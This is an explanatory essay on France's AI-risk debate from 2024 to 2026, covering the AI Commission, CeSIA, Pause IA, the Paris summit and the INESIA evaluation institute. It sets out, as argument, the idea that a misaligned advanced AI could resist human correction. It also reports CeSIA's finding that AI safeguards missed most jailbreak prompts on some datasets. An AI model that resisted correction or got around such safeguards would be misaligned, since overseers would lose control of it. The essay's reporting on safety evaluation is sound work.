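# CeSIA, Pause IA and INESIA in the French debate on AI risk

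## The official scepticism of 2024 and the groups that contested it

The French debate on the dangers of advanced AI took its present shape in 2024. In its report that year, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed expert group, urged heavy public investment in AI and set aside warnings that it could end humanity. Two private organisations have argued the other side. CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), directed by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is an independent Paris centre for AI safety research, teaching and policy. Pause IA campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The state created its own evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025.

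The warnings concern existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Governments can respond to other harms that people attribute to AI by compensating fraud victims or retraining workers, but they could not reverse either of these outcomes. The usual argument is that developers may build systems that outperform people at most tasks, but do not yet know how to guarantee that such systems will pursue the intended aims. A system with other aims and superior abilities could resist correction, and people might notice too late. One can reject any step of this argument, or grant that all the steps are possible and still think them too remote to guide policy, which is close to what the AI Commission did.

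### The commission's case

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne announced the commission in September 2023, and President Emmanuel Macron received its report on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research-data centre CASD. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, board president of the École normale supérieure (ENS), and the economist Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France. The commission heard 600 experts and stakeholders and made 25 recommendations, which would cost €5 billion of public money a year for five years.

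The AI Commission answered no to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?", but said people should be vigilant, as with any tool. It argued that a generative model picks each next fragment of text based on its probability given the training data, and that people supply the meaning. No AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, it said, so none could threaten humanity as a whole. The commission also cited past fears that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was baseless, and that electricity would kill people in the street. Railways did cause serious accidents, it acknowledged, and public authorities dealt with them. It considered a single general fear of AI a poor guide because AI would arrive as many different tools, each needing its own precautions.

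The commissioners expected AI to assist people in every task by the end of the decade, and machines to overtake humans in more and more areas. But they expected this to happen gradually. The pace matters because a government that sees a danger growing slowly has time to test systems and change the rules.

The commission also warned against holding back, estimating that AI could add between €250 billion and €420 billion to French GDP after ten years. It cited the example of China under the Ming and Qing dynasties, which restricted trade for fear of new technologies. Chinese income per head was 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France in the mid-17th century and only a tenth of it by 1900, by which time foreign powers had imposed unequal treaties on China. The commissioners also warned that France might lose "control of our future", but they meant dependence on the United States and China.

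Together, these arguments form a serious position. If the feared harm was hypothetical and beyond any existing system, warning signs were likely, and history had already shown the drawbacks of abstaining, then a sensible state would adopt AI and build the means to test the most advanced systems. The commission did recommend a national capacity for evaluation.

The commissioners' claim that today's AI would not end humanity does not answer the best-known warnings of 2023, which were about systems that nobody had yet built. They conceded much of the premise of those warnings by telling readers to prepare for machines that surpass humans in "many, many areas". They described a possible dystopia of weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated power, but left out loss of human control. Gradual progress, which they forecast without giving a source, would not by itself prevent this, because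 a society can hand over control in small and profitable steps. The railway comparison is also limited, because rail accidents left the authorities able to learn from them, and a loss of control might not.

The AI Commission had more data on employment. It compared 321 French firms that first adopted AI in the two years after 2018 with 897 that still had not, and total employment grew faster in the adopters. It admitted that an adopter's new jobs might come at the expense of its competitors, and that firms using AI for marketing or administration had cut some middle-level posts. The figures also predate generative AI, for which the commission relied mainly on studies that score how easily AI could take over each task in an occupation. One, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), found that 5.1% of jobs worldwide had high potential for automation and 13.4% had high potential for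 augmentation, where AI helps the worker. The commission concluded that the overall effect on the number of jobs should be positive.

Parliament took up the report quickly. Its office for science and technology, OPECST, questioned the commission's two chairs on 26 March, in a hearing recorded in *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). In a later report for the same office, the deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin wrote that AI, partly because of science fiction, arouses excessive hopes and fears that are "pas toujours justifiées" (not always justified). This is milder than the commission's answer and covers fears of every kind, but it suggests that the commission was not alone in its scepticism.

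### Who sat on the commission

Four of the AI Commission's fifteen members had ties to companies that build general-purpose AI models. Arthur Mensch co-founded and ran Mistral AI, the leading French developer. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it. Yann Le Cun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral directed research at Google. The report's membership page lists the members without their employers, and the Commission stated that all members served in a personal capacity.

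The interests and the advice do overlap in places. The commission concluded that open foundation models, which outsiders can download and modify, pose no significantly greater risk than closed ones, and recommended supporting them. It named Meta and Mistral as companies that had partly opened their models. It also proposed a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France and a €10 billion investment fund, which could benefit a firm like Mistral.

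These members' stake in AI is a reason to check the evidence more carefully where a conclusion suits their companies, but it does not show that they shaped the verdict on extinction or argued in bad faith. The report represents what the commission called a majority consensus, and that majority included academics and a trade unionist. Le Cun had publicly dismissed fears of extinction for years. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction as a real risk, so a stake in AI does not predict a person's view of the danger.

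### Three charges in the counter-report

Fourteen experts and five organisations backed a counter-report, "IA : nos craintes pour la France" (AI: our fears for France), whose title inverts that of the commission's report. Three of its charges concern how the commission handled sources and can be checked against the commission's text.

One criticism, that the AI Commission confused two well-known documents, is correct. The commission described a declaration from the spring of 2023 that ranked preventing extinction from AI with preventing pandemics and nuclear conflict. This is the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The footnote, however, cites "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The error matters somewhat because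 people can endorse the statement, which sets a priority but prescribes no policy, and still reject a pause. A reader who followed the footnote would conclude that everyone who worried about extinction was asking for one.

The charge about jobs, that the commission cited a forecast of 30% of work being replaced and then ignored it, is only partly correct. The employment chapter contains no such forecast, but it does cite an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study in which 60% of jobs are highly exposed to AI and about half of those, or about 30% of all jobs, have high potential for automation. This potential is a measure of exposure, with no date attached, and does not mean that employers will replace anyone. The commission explained this and argued that such numbers should be treated as upper limits because they are based on the assumption that automating every automatable task is profitable,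 which was far from true, and because they leave out tasks that do not exist yet.

Still, the critics were partly right. "Ignored" is too strong, because the commissioners described and discussed the IMF study, but they left its figure out of the summary at the head of the chapter, where most readers would look for one. The summary says that AI could directly replace just 5% of jobs in a country like France, which matches the ILO's figure. The IMF's is about six times as large. The commissioners never explained the preference, and elsewhere in the chapter they praised both studies for avoiding the errors of a discredited 2013 forecast.

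The third charge, that the commission dismissed cyber risk in two sentences without a reference, is accurate for the chapter on whether to fear AI. The first sentence compares criminals who use generative AI with the robbers who began using getaway cars a century ago. In the second, the commission says nothing suggests that AI will permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and those who protect the public, provided the latter adopt it too. It gave no footnote for either sentence and no other support for this forecast. The next sentence, on biological and chemical weapons, cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a later chapter, the commission said it had found no evidence that open models pose greater biological or cyber risks than closed ones, but the reference it gave was again to RAND's work on biology. The commission did list cybercrime and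 cyberterrorism among the risks of AI and call for investment in cybersecurity.

The wrong footnote and the selective summary do not refute the commission's main argument, but the errors are concentrated in the passages on what might go badly wrong. The chapters on growth and productivity, by contrast, have footnotes on almost every page.

### CeSIA

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French association that had spent two years teaching students about AI safety. In a 2024 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, CeSIA said this work had reached more than 1,000 students and steered over 30 people towards careers in the field. CeSIA was founded in May 2024 according to the request, but in March according to a later announcement. At first it was legally part of EffiSciences.

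In CeSIA's founding team, Segerie was executive director and Alexandre Variengien, a co-founder who had worked on the internal mechanisms of language models, was head of research. Florent Berthet ran operations, Manuel Bimich ran strategy, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director. They budgeted $338,000 for the first twelve months, including $212,000 for salaries, and had already raised $150,000. By the time of the announcement, before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CeSIA had eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers.

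Segerie came to the job from machine learning. His personal website lists research at Inria, the national computer science institute, and at Neurospin, a brain-imaging centre, and a year as technical head of a five-person start-up that tried to build a search engine for academic papers. His safety research has covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the theory of training models on human judgements of their answers. He taught on AI safety programmes in London and Berkeley, and later initiated and co-led the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign.

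Teaching is the oldest part of CeSIA's work. ML4Good, a ten-day course that Segerie designed to bring students and young researchers into technical AI safety, began in France and spread to countries including Switzerland, Germany and Brazil. CeSIA also teaches for credit at ENS Ulm and in the MVA master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the country's most selective institutions. It describes these as the only accredited courses in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. It was turning the material into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. To reach a wider public, it advised or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month.

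CeSIA's main research project is BELLS, the Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards. It tests the monitoring software that companies place around a language model to catch dangerous requests and answers, whereas most benchmarks test the model itself. CeSIA ran a range of these safeguards on several datasets and found that each had a detection rate below 34.2% on at least one dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to average performance, but it matters because attackers can look for a safeguard's weak points. The OECD has included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

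CeSIA has said openly that technical work helps by "creating new narratives" to present in discussions of risk. On the Manifund page, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked whether such a small, new group could do advocacy, research and teaching at once. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work, and explained that the research also gave it access to public institutions that wanted its tools and expertise. BELLS therefore serves to persuade as well as to measure. This does not make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason for other groups to repeat them.

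CeSIA's funding also raises the question of interest. The funders it named included Effektiv Spenden, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and it also mentioned a recently established Swedish foundation without naming it. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps. Several of the private funders are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and that has long ranked AI among the gravest threats. Berthet had earlier co-founded the movement's French association. These donors do not profit when a government takes existential risk seriously, but they choose to pay people who already do, and an organisation with such backing would struggle to announce that the danger had been exaggerated. CeSIA also has links with industry. One of its advisers worked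 at Anthropic, and its board included Milo Rignell of the French AI company LightOn. As with Mensch and Le Cun, funding helps to explain why these people are in the debate, but it does not show whether they are right.

### Pause IA

CeSIA says its mission is to educate people about risks and their solutions, and it has held round tables with Mistral, the data protection authority and the national cybersecurity agency. Pause IA, the French branch of the PauseAI group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree on an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

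The AI Commission's arguments against holding back do not fully address the proposal for an international halt. The commission argued that France could keep AI out only by isolating itself like North Korea, and that a country that sits out a technological revolution falls under the power of those that take part. Both arguments count against France stopping alone. Under an international halt, France's rivals would stop too, and existing tools could continue to spread through the economy. The difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree and checking that they comply. The commission itself proposed something similarly ambitious, a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards.

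The commission's report also included a figure that Pause IA could use. In an online Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA in May and June 2023, 68% of French respondents thought there should be a pause in the development of AI, as did 74% of Americans and 79% of Chinese. The commissioners treated the result as a sign of how closely fascination and fear go together, then turned to the history of the railways. The result does not show how long respondents thought a pause should last or which systems it should cover.

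## Protest and dissent at the Paris summit of February 2025

Eleven months after the AI Commission reported, the French government presented much the same view of AI at an international summit. Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anne Bouverot, one of the commission's two chairs, helped prepare it as the president's special envoy. An international halt to AI development would need the agreement of governments, and dozens were coming to Paris, so Pause IA tried to use the occasion. Other French critics of AI did too, but their complaints were quite different.

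### From "safety" to "action"

The series of international AI summits began in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul in May 2024. The British hosts admitted no more than 100 people, representing about 30 countries, and limited the discussion to the dangers of the most capable systems. The French brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli wrote that the new name reflected a change of purpose, since "action" meant the adoption of AI. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, likened the French format to the annual UN climate conferences.

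The summit's programme had five tracks: AI that serves the public, jobs, culture and innovation, trust, and international rules. Deputies at the Assemblée nationale heard about them in the week before the summit. Safety had no separate track and came under trust. In that track, ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency, presented several months of work with French and foreign partners, according to its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). The government had created INESIA, its AI evaluation institute, ten days before the summit opened.

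The investment announcements drew more attention. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion European plan, including €50 billion of public money. The French total consisted of pledges for the coming years, including up to €70 billion for data centres from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield. It was still more than four times the €25 billion of public money that the AI Commission had wanted over five years.

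Macron said at the end of the first day that "We want to accelerate, we want to reduce the gap", in a speech quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *AI Action Summit* (2025). He also warned that "if we regulate before we innovate, we will cut ourselves off from innovation". He told regional newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation", according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025). The commission had given a similar answer to its own question about fear. When Macron described a European model of AI, he spoke of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. Caroli noticed that he had left out safety and fundamental rights, on which the European Union had based its AI policy since 2020.

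### The declaration

The summit's final text, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, is very short. Its signatories promised to widen access to AI, seek good outcomes for labour markets, make AI environmentally sustainable and cooperate on governance. They agreed on few concrete steps: a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, more work on environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study employment.

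The signatories undertook to ensure that "AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). Because this list includes "safe", Caroli slightly overstates the case in saying that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. But "safe" is only one of seven adjectives, and none of the concrete steps concerns testing frontier models or what to do if people lose control of one.

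CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the summit statement. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and the Seoul one 11. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired a later parliamentary hearing on the summit, said the Americans refused because they wanted to keep their lead whatever it took, and the British because they wanted to leave themselves room to advance.

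The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter of 2023, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and the British reason resembles this complaint. But within days of the summit the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that it wanted firmer language on national security more than on existential risk.

### What Pause IA planned

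Pause IA intended to hold a public conference in Paris on the Saturday or Sunday before the leaders met. Its *Presentation Document* gives the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI" and a timetable from 9.30 am to 5.30 pm, with talks, round tables, an exhibition and a competition for young researchers. Pause IA also planned to present its draft international treaty there. The organisers hoped for more than 200 people, at least ten partner organisations and wide press coverage, and they invited officials, journalists and concerned citizens.

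When they wrote this, they had not confirmed an auditorium, set a date or named any speakers. It is unclear whether the conference took place, as no account of it has surfaced.

In *Next International Protest*, PauseAI, the parent organisation of Pause IA, called for demonstrations in 18 places between 7 and 11 February, including Paris, New York, Kinshasa and Melbourne. Paris was first on the list, but the call does not establish that anyone came, and no turnout figure for Paris is known. Turnout was probably small, because a later protest in London, with 300 participants, was the largest on AI safety up to that time.

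PauseAI objected that the organisers had given safety very little time on the agenda, and asked delegates to make it the summit's focus. It wanted them to work on treaties and regulations against "serious and existential risks", plan international bodies that could enforce these, and share good practice. Vinje (2025), an update to signatories of PauseAI's petition, asked for safety to be the focus of future summits too. These requests are milder than the halt that PauseAI ultimately wants, and a delegate who thought a halt unrealistic could have accepted all of them.

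*Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, in the London local paper Westminster Extra, reported that British campaigners wanted the leaders in Paris to agree an "AI Pause Treaty". A leaked draft of the declaration had already shown them that it would contain little on safety. In France, Pause IA later found it easier to get press coverage. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced its November 2026 march eight days ahead.

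### CeSIA and the other safety critics

CeSIA had spent its first year building contacts with Mistral and public agencies, and the summit brought the people it wanted to persuade to its own city. It is unclear what CeSIA and Segerie did there or how they judged the result at the time. The nearest evidence is a newsletter CeSIA published after the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (seven chakras and zero constraint for AI). The "chakras" were the seven pillars of the Delhi declaration, among them the democratisation of AI resources. The title's complaint, that governments had agreed on themes and constrained nobody, applies equally well to the Paris declaration, but CeSIA was writing about the Delhi one.

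Other people worried about existential risk criticised the Paris summit immediately and harshly. One objection was that frontier models had become far more capable since Bletchley, yet governments had done less about the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accuses the participants of "boosterism" when they should have considered what artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) would mean. Similarly, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that France, the host, "wants to race, but isn't looking at the road ahead".

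They also objected that the host had an interest in the outcome. According to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Macron had turned a safety meeting into a showcase for Mistral and other French companies. The investment announcements and Macron's speech support this. A government courting investors for data centres is badly placed to warn them that the technology may be uncontrollable.

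A host with other priorities might not have obtained much more. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that hasty legislation could kill AI, and his government would not sign even the mild text on offer. The larger number of participants also made consensus harder, and earlier summits had produced voluntary promises rather than rules. Many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had kept them by the time of the Paris meeting, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework there, and they showed new products instead.

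Several of the summit's roughly 100 side events, held over some ten days, dealt with the loss of human control over AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January, and spoke about frontier risks at a series of these events. People already concerned about these risks discussed them at length, but most of the leaders at the Grand Palais spoke about other subjects.

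### The organisers' answer

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, defended the summit before deputies on 18 March, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). She called it an "immense succès". Her main argument was that France had invited countries from all over the world, including those with no AI companies, because a technology that would transform every society could not be left to a few large firms. She pointed to Current AI, a new foundation with an initial €400 million for open models and other projects of public value, and to a coalition for more sustainable AI. She was conciliatory about the British refusal, saying that the United Kingdom had done a lot of the preparatory work and that France still hoped to win it over.

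She also argued that Europe had to catch up. The race was only beginning, she said, and the United States and China meant to impose their technologies along with a different vision of AI. She said Europe had to build AI, not just consume or regulate it.

The hosts had good reasons to invite more countries. A loss of control over AI would affect countries that were not at the Bletchley summit, and rules written by 30 governments may not bind the rest. But the hosts could have invited more countries and still focused the summit on frontier safety.

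The case for catching up depends on who was right in the disagreement of 2024. If the AI Commission was right that danger would grow slowly and visibly, Europe would gain wealth and influence from having its own companies and could still correct its course. If the safety critics are right, another serious competitor gives the others more reason to hurry. Chappaz did not discuss this possibility in her opening statement. She said that European law should govern the uses of AI, not the technology itself. PauseAI wants roughly the reverse, because it fears what a sufficiently capable system might do regardless of its intended use.

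### Hiatus and the case against AI as it already exists

The best-documented French dissent from that week came from people who did not talk about extinction. On the afternoon of 10 February, the philosopher Éric Sadin and the journalists' union SNJ held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, close to the Grand Palais. The artists' unions that supported it said its purpose was to hear evidence of what AI was doing to people and their work (Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices, *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA*, 2025). The international press covered it, including VOA in *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025). Three days earlier, students from an anti-industrial assembly had blocked a university building on the Condorcet campus, according to a press release from AGAIP (2025).

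The broadest of these efforts was Hiatus, a coalition initiated by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and launched just before the summit. Its manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), has 22 initial signatories, who come from long-established organisations such as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the Solidaires trade unions, the teachers' union SNES-FSU, a magistrates' union and Attac, and from an association for farmers' self-built tools and a group of rebel scientists. Neither CeSIA nor Pause IA is among the initial signatories.

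The signatories object to AI as an industry. Chips and data centres consume minerals, water and energy. Workers who maintain the systems, many of them in poorer countries, face exploitation, while employees in fields from farming to the arts lose skills and come under closer managerial control. In public services, AI accompanies austerity and worsens discrimination. The signatories say the EU's AI Act promotes a market in the name of regulation. They consider the race with America and China harmful, and also absurd because Europe has probably already lost it. They demand democratic control of AI and a "drastic limitation" of its uses.

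La Quadrature du Net applied this reasoning to the summit. It objected to planned AI deployments in health, education, the armed forces and the national employment agency, and to a draft law that would let data centres bypass local planning and environmental protections. The group said the growth of data centres in Marseille had delayed the electrification of the docks, so cruise ships kept polluting a nearby district. It also warned that Europe was heading towards "techno-fascism" by imitating its rivals. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence it gave, but its complaints about energy, planning law and public services concern decisions already under way.

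PauseAI and Hiatus both opposed the race to build AI and rejected the idea that it was inevitable, but they explained it differently. The Hiatus signatories thought governments invoked geopolitical competition to justify their policies and silence critics. PauseAI treats the race as a real coordination problem, in which some leaders keep going because they fear a worse outcome if they drop out alone, so it wants a treaty that binds everyone. The Hiatus signatories also worried about handing "crucial social functions" such as health and education to AI when it was too early to judge the major consequences. This brought them closer to PauseAI, because it resembles the fear that a society might give up control in small steps, but they were thinking of patients, pupils and staff, and did not suggest that the systems might pursue aims of their own.

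The remedies proposed by PauseAI and Hiatus hardly overlap, and neither group would achieve its main aim through the other's success. If every government signed PauseAI's treaty, the employment agency could keep using its existing AI and the data centres in Marseille could keep running. American and Chinese laboratories could still train the next frontier model if France adopted the whole Hiatus programme. Someone could support both groups, and limits on data centres might serve both to some extent.

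Many critics of AI's present harms regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction. The Hiatus manifesto does not accuse anyone of this, but the journalist Rémi Noyon described the accusation as well known by the autumn of 2026. *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?* (Noyon, 2026) compared the quarrel with the one over climate collapse a decade earlier, when people who spoke of a "hothouse" planet were accused of neglecting who would suffer, when, and to whose benefit. More gradual accounts prevailed for a time, then the idea of tipping points brought catastrophe back into the discussion. Noyon had sided with the sceptics on AI, but admitted that he had begun to doubt whether they were right.

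## INESIA, the state's AI evaluation institute, from 2025 to 2026

Ten days before the Paris summit opened, the French government created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), a public institute to test for some of the dangers of advanced AI. Safety critics nonetheless accused the government of neglecting those dangers at the summit. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, in late 2023. INESIA's creation may mean that the state was less sceptical than the AI Commission's report implies. That depends on what INESIA tests for, because a government can check whether AI helps hackers without believing that humans will lose control of it.

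### The Institut Montaigne's proposals

The idea of a French body to evaluate AI predates the commission's report. Milo Rignell proposed it in two notes for the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank whose members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and many large French companies. The first, *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), came out five months after ChatGPT. Rignell argued that machine-learning systems are hard to predict or explain because they learn from examples instead of following set rules, and that their behaviour can change suddenly in unfamiliar conditions. He said that aligning their objectives with the general interest would become a major problem as they gained ability and autonomy. In an annex he cited leading researchers who gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, and added that researchers had so far greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

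Rignell made much of the usual argument for existential risk, although in his summary he wrote of threats to national and international resilience and did not mention extinction. He also argued that Europe had fallen so far behind the United States and China that safe AI was its best way to stand out commercially. His ten recommendations included a €100 million project to build safe general-purpose systems. Under others, a future French AI regulator would run a trial of the European audit process, keep a database of AI failures and, with the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, let companies check their compliance without legal consequences.

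By the second note, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), Rignell thought France was late. He wanted an evaluation centre in the first half of 2024, built from existing bodies and perhaps hosted by LNE. It would test the most capable models, coordinate French work on technical standards and help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. National security was part of the plan from the beginning, since the centre would also inform the French security and intelligence services about AI.

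Parliament would later turn the centre into an independent authority with the power to supervise general-purpose AI directly. Rignell's example was nuclear power, where France had a safety authority with 516 staff and a budget of €68 million, and a separate technical institute with a budget of €288 million. He admitted that the comparison was limited, because AI did not yet have a comparable industrial base in France. But it showed that France spent much more on nuclear safety research and evaluation than on regulation.

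He insisted on independence from the government as well as from companies. He argued that governments want to stay at the forefront of AI, which could tempt them to play down its risks and spend less on evaluating them, especially if building better systems became more dangerous. He therefore preferred an independent authority to an agency attached to the government, such as the cybersecurity agency ANSSI.

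Two months later, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission recommended a national evaluation capacity in the same report in which it dismissed existential risk. Rignell had consulted Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, and Joëlle Barral, a commission member from Google, for his earlier proposal. He had also consulted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI, and he later sat on CeSIA's board. People who disagreed about extinction could agree on an evaluation institute because sceptics could expect it to reassure the public and help companies, while those who feared a loss of control could expect it to find warning signs.

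Officials had probably begun work before either proposal was complete. Around the time of the Paris summit, Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI programme, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the public bodies behind INESIA had been working together on AI evaluation for over a year. If so, they started before the AI Commission reported in March 2024, and its recommendation supported work already under way. Rignell had also consulted Le Voyer.

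### Four bodies and two masters

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. According to InDiplomacy, she said it would help people understand AI models "to build trust" and let everyone use AI with confidence. The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) also presents INESIA as a way to create trust, in a passage on how the French should "tame" AI through education and public discussion.

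The government set up INESIA as a joint programme of four existing bodies rather than a new legal entity. Their researchers and engineers work to a common strategy. The Prime Minister's general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) steer the programme.

ANSSI knows how attackers break into computer systems, and it already had teams that evaluate and certify the security of digital products. Inria leads the research and is supposed to involve the rest of the French scientific community. LNE has the most experience of testing AI. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over more than 15 years. Most of these must predate today's general-purpose models, however. LNE's AI evaluation team also had only about 15 people in early 2024, according to the Institut Montaigne.

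The fourth body is PEReN, the economy ministry's centre of technical expertise on digital regulation. It works with an Inria project, RegalIA, which builds tools to find out how large platforms such as Amazon and Booking.com set prices and rank offers. That experience is useful for testing an AI model whose maker does not reveal how it works.

INESIA has a wider remit than the foreign institutes. In the interview with Inria, Le Voyer called it a "major difference" that INESIA works within the AI Act and covers ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. It is meant to supply measures and test procedures for Articles 8 to 15 of the act, which require robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, among other things, of "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. Le Voyer also expected INESIA to compare models' performance, with new benchmarks in French where necessary.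 For the summit, Inria, LNE and other partners were preparing a public ranking of language models, to be tested partly on questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination.

The economy ministry had similar priorities. In a statement quoted in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), it presented security tools as a way to help AI develop and to set rules for its use in sensitive fields such as medicine and education. LNE also described public trust as fundamental to the widespread adoption of AI, a position close to the AI Commission's.

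A broad remit is defensible because a faulty medical system can hurt patients now and the AI Act requires someone to know how to test it. But the same specialists may have to divide their time between school-exam benchmarks, help for regulators and the study of frontier models.

### Budget and powers

INESIA's staff numbers and cost are unclear. LNE mentioned support from France 2030, a national investment plan, but gave no amount. The Prime Minister's 2026 budget is only a rough guide. A Sénat opinion lists 18 new posts for the whole of SGDSN, while other services in the same budget programme lose 25. *Un budget 2026 en hausse face aux cyberattaques et menaces hybrides*, by the senators Cadic and Vallet, puts spending on the coordination of security and defence at €431 million, up from €406 million in 2025, but that covers far more than AI.

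Even if all 18 posts had gone to INESIA, which is unlikely, they would have been about a third of the minimum Rignell recommended. He wanted at least ten people to help companies and 40 to 50 more to evaluate the safety and cybersecurity of models. The four bodies can assign existing employees to INESIA, so it may have more staff than the budget suggests. For comparison, the Institut Montaigne reported that the British government had committed £100 million a year to its own institute.

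INESIA cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop a release because the government set it up without a law granting such powers. Its lack of legal personality is not the reason, since the French data protection authority, CNIL, has none either but can inspect and fine companies under powers Parliament gave it by law. So far, France has only the first of Rignell's two stages.

The British institute also began without legal powers and tested models that companies agreed to share. It differs from INESIA mainly in having a large budget and its own staff. France joined an arrangement at the 2023 Bletchley summit meant to let several governments test the largest companies' models before release. Rignell hoped that a French centre would use it. It is unclear whether any company has given INESIA a model under this arrangement.

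Under the AI Act, the European Commission has stronger powers than INESIA. It can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the European market. INESIA, whose stated tasks include helping to implement the act, could influence such a decision by providing tests or evidence. But if it found an alarming ability in a new American model, it would have to persuade the company or the Commission to act.

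### The international network and Inria's programme

Through INESIA, France joined a network of ten AI safety institutes, which also includes those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. According to Le Voyer, the members run joint experiments in which they test a set of models on the same benchmarks in different countries and interpret the results together. This can reveal problems that one country would miss, such as biases that appear only in some languages or cultures. It also gives a small institute access to methods it lacks the resources to develop alone.

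The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, and ANSSI now describes it as a network of AI evaluation institutes. INESIA's name has included both *évaluation* and *sécurité* from the start, although *sécurité* suggests protection against attackers more than *sûreté*, the word Rignell used for the danger that a system itself will fail. The network's new name suits governments that prefer to discuss measurement, but it does not show that the members have stopped studying loss of control.

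The institutes also need better science. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, told Inria that teams around the world were studying evaluation without an organised effort, while new models came out every month. Le Voyer had named an Inria-led research programme as one of INESIA's missions, but it seems to have taken about 20 months to launch. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from the research agency CNRS's scientific information service, reported on 1 October 2026 that Inria was launching a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems.

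That is the clearest figure for French public spending on this work. The whole programme will cost little more than a tenth of what Rignell said Britain had committed to its institute for a single year. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the French total leaves out the salaries that ANSSI, LNE and PEReN already pay.

### The scientific day of December 2026

INESIA presented its work at a conference on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its creation. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described the institute's first publications as an attempt by France to gain influence in AI safety while it is far behind the United States and China in building models. Rignell had recommended much the same strategy in 2023.

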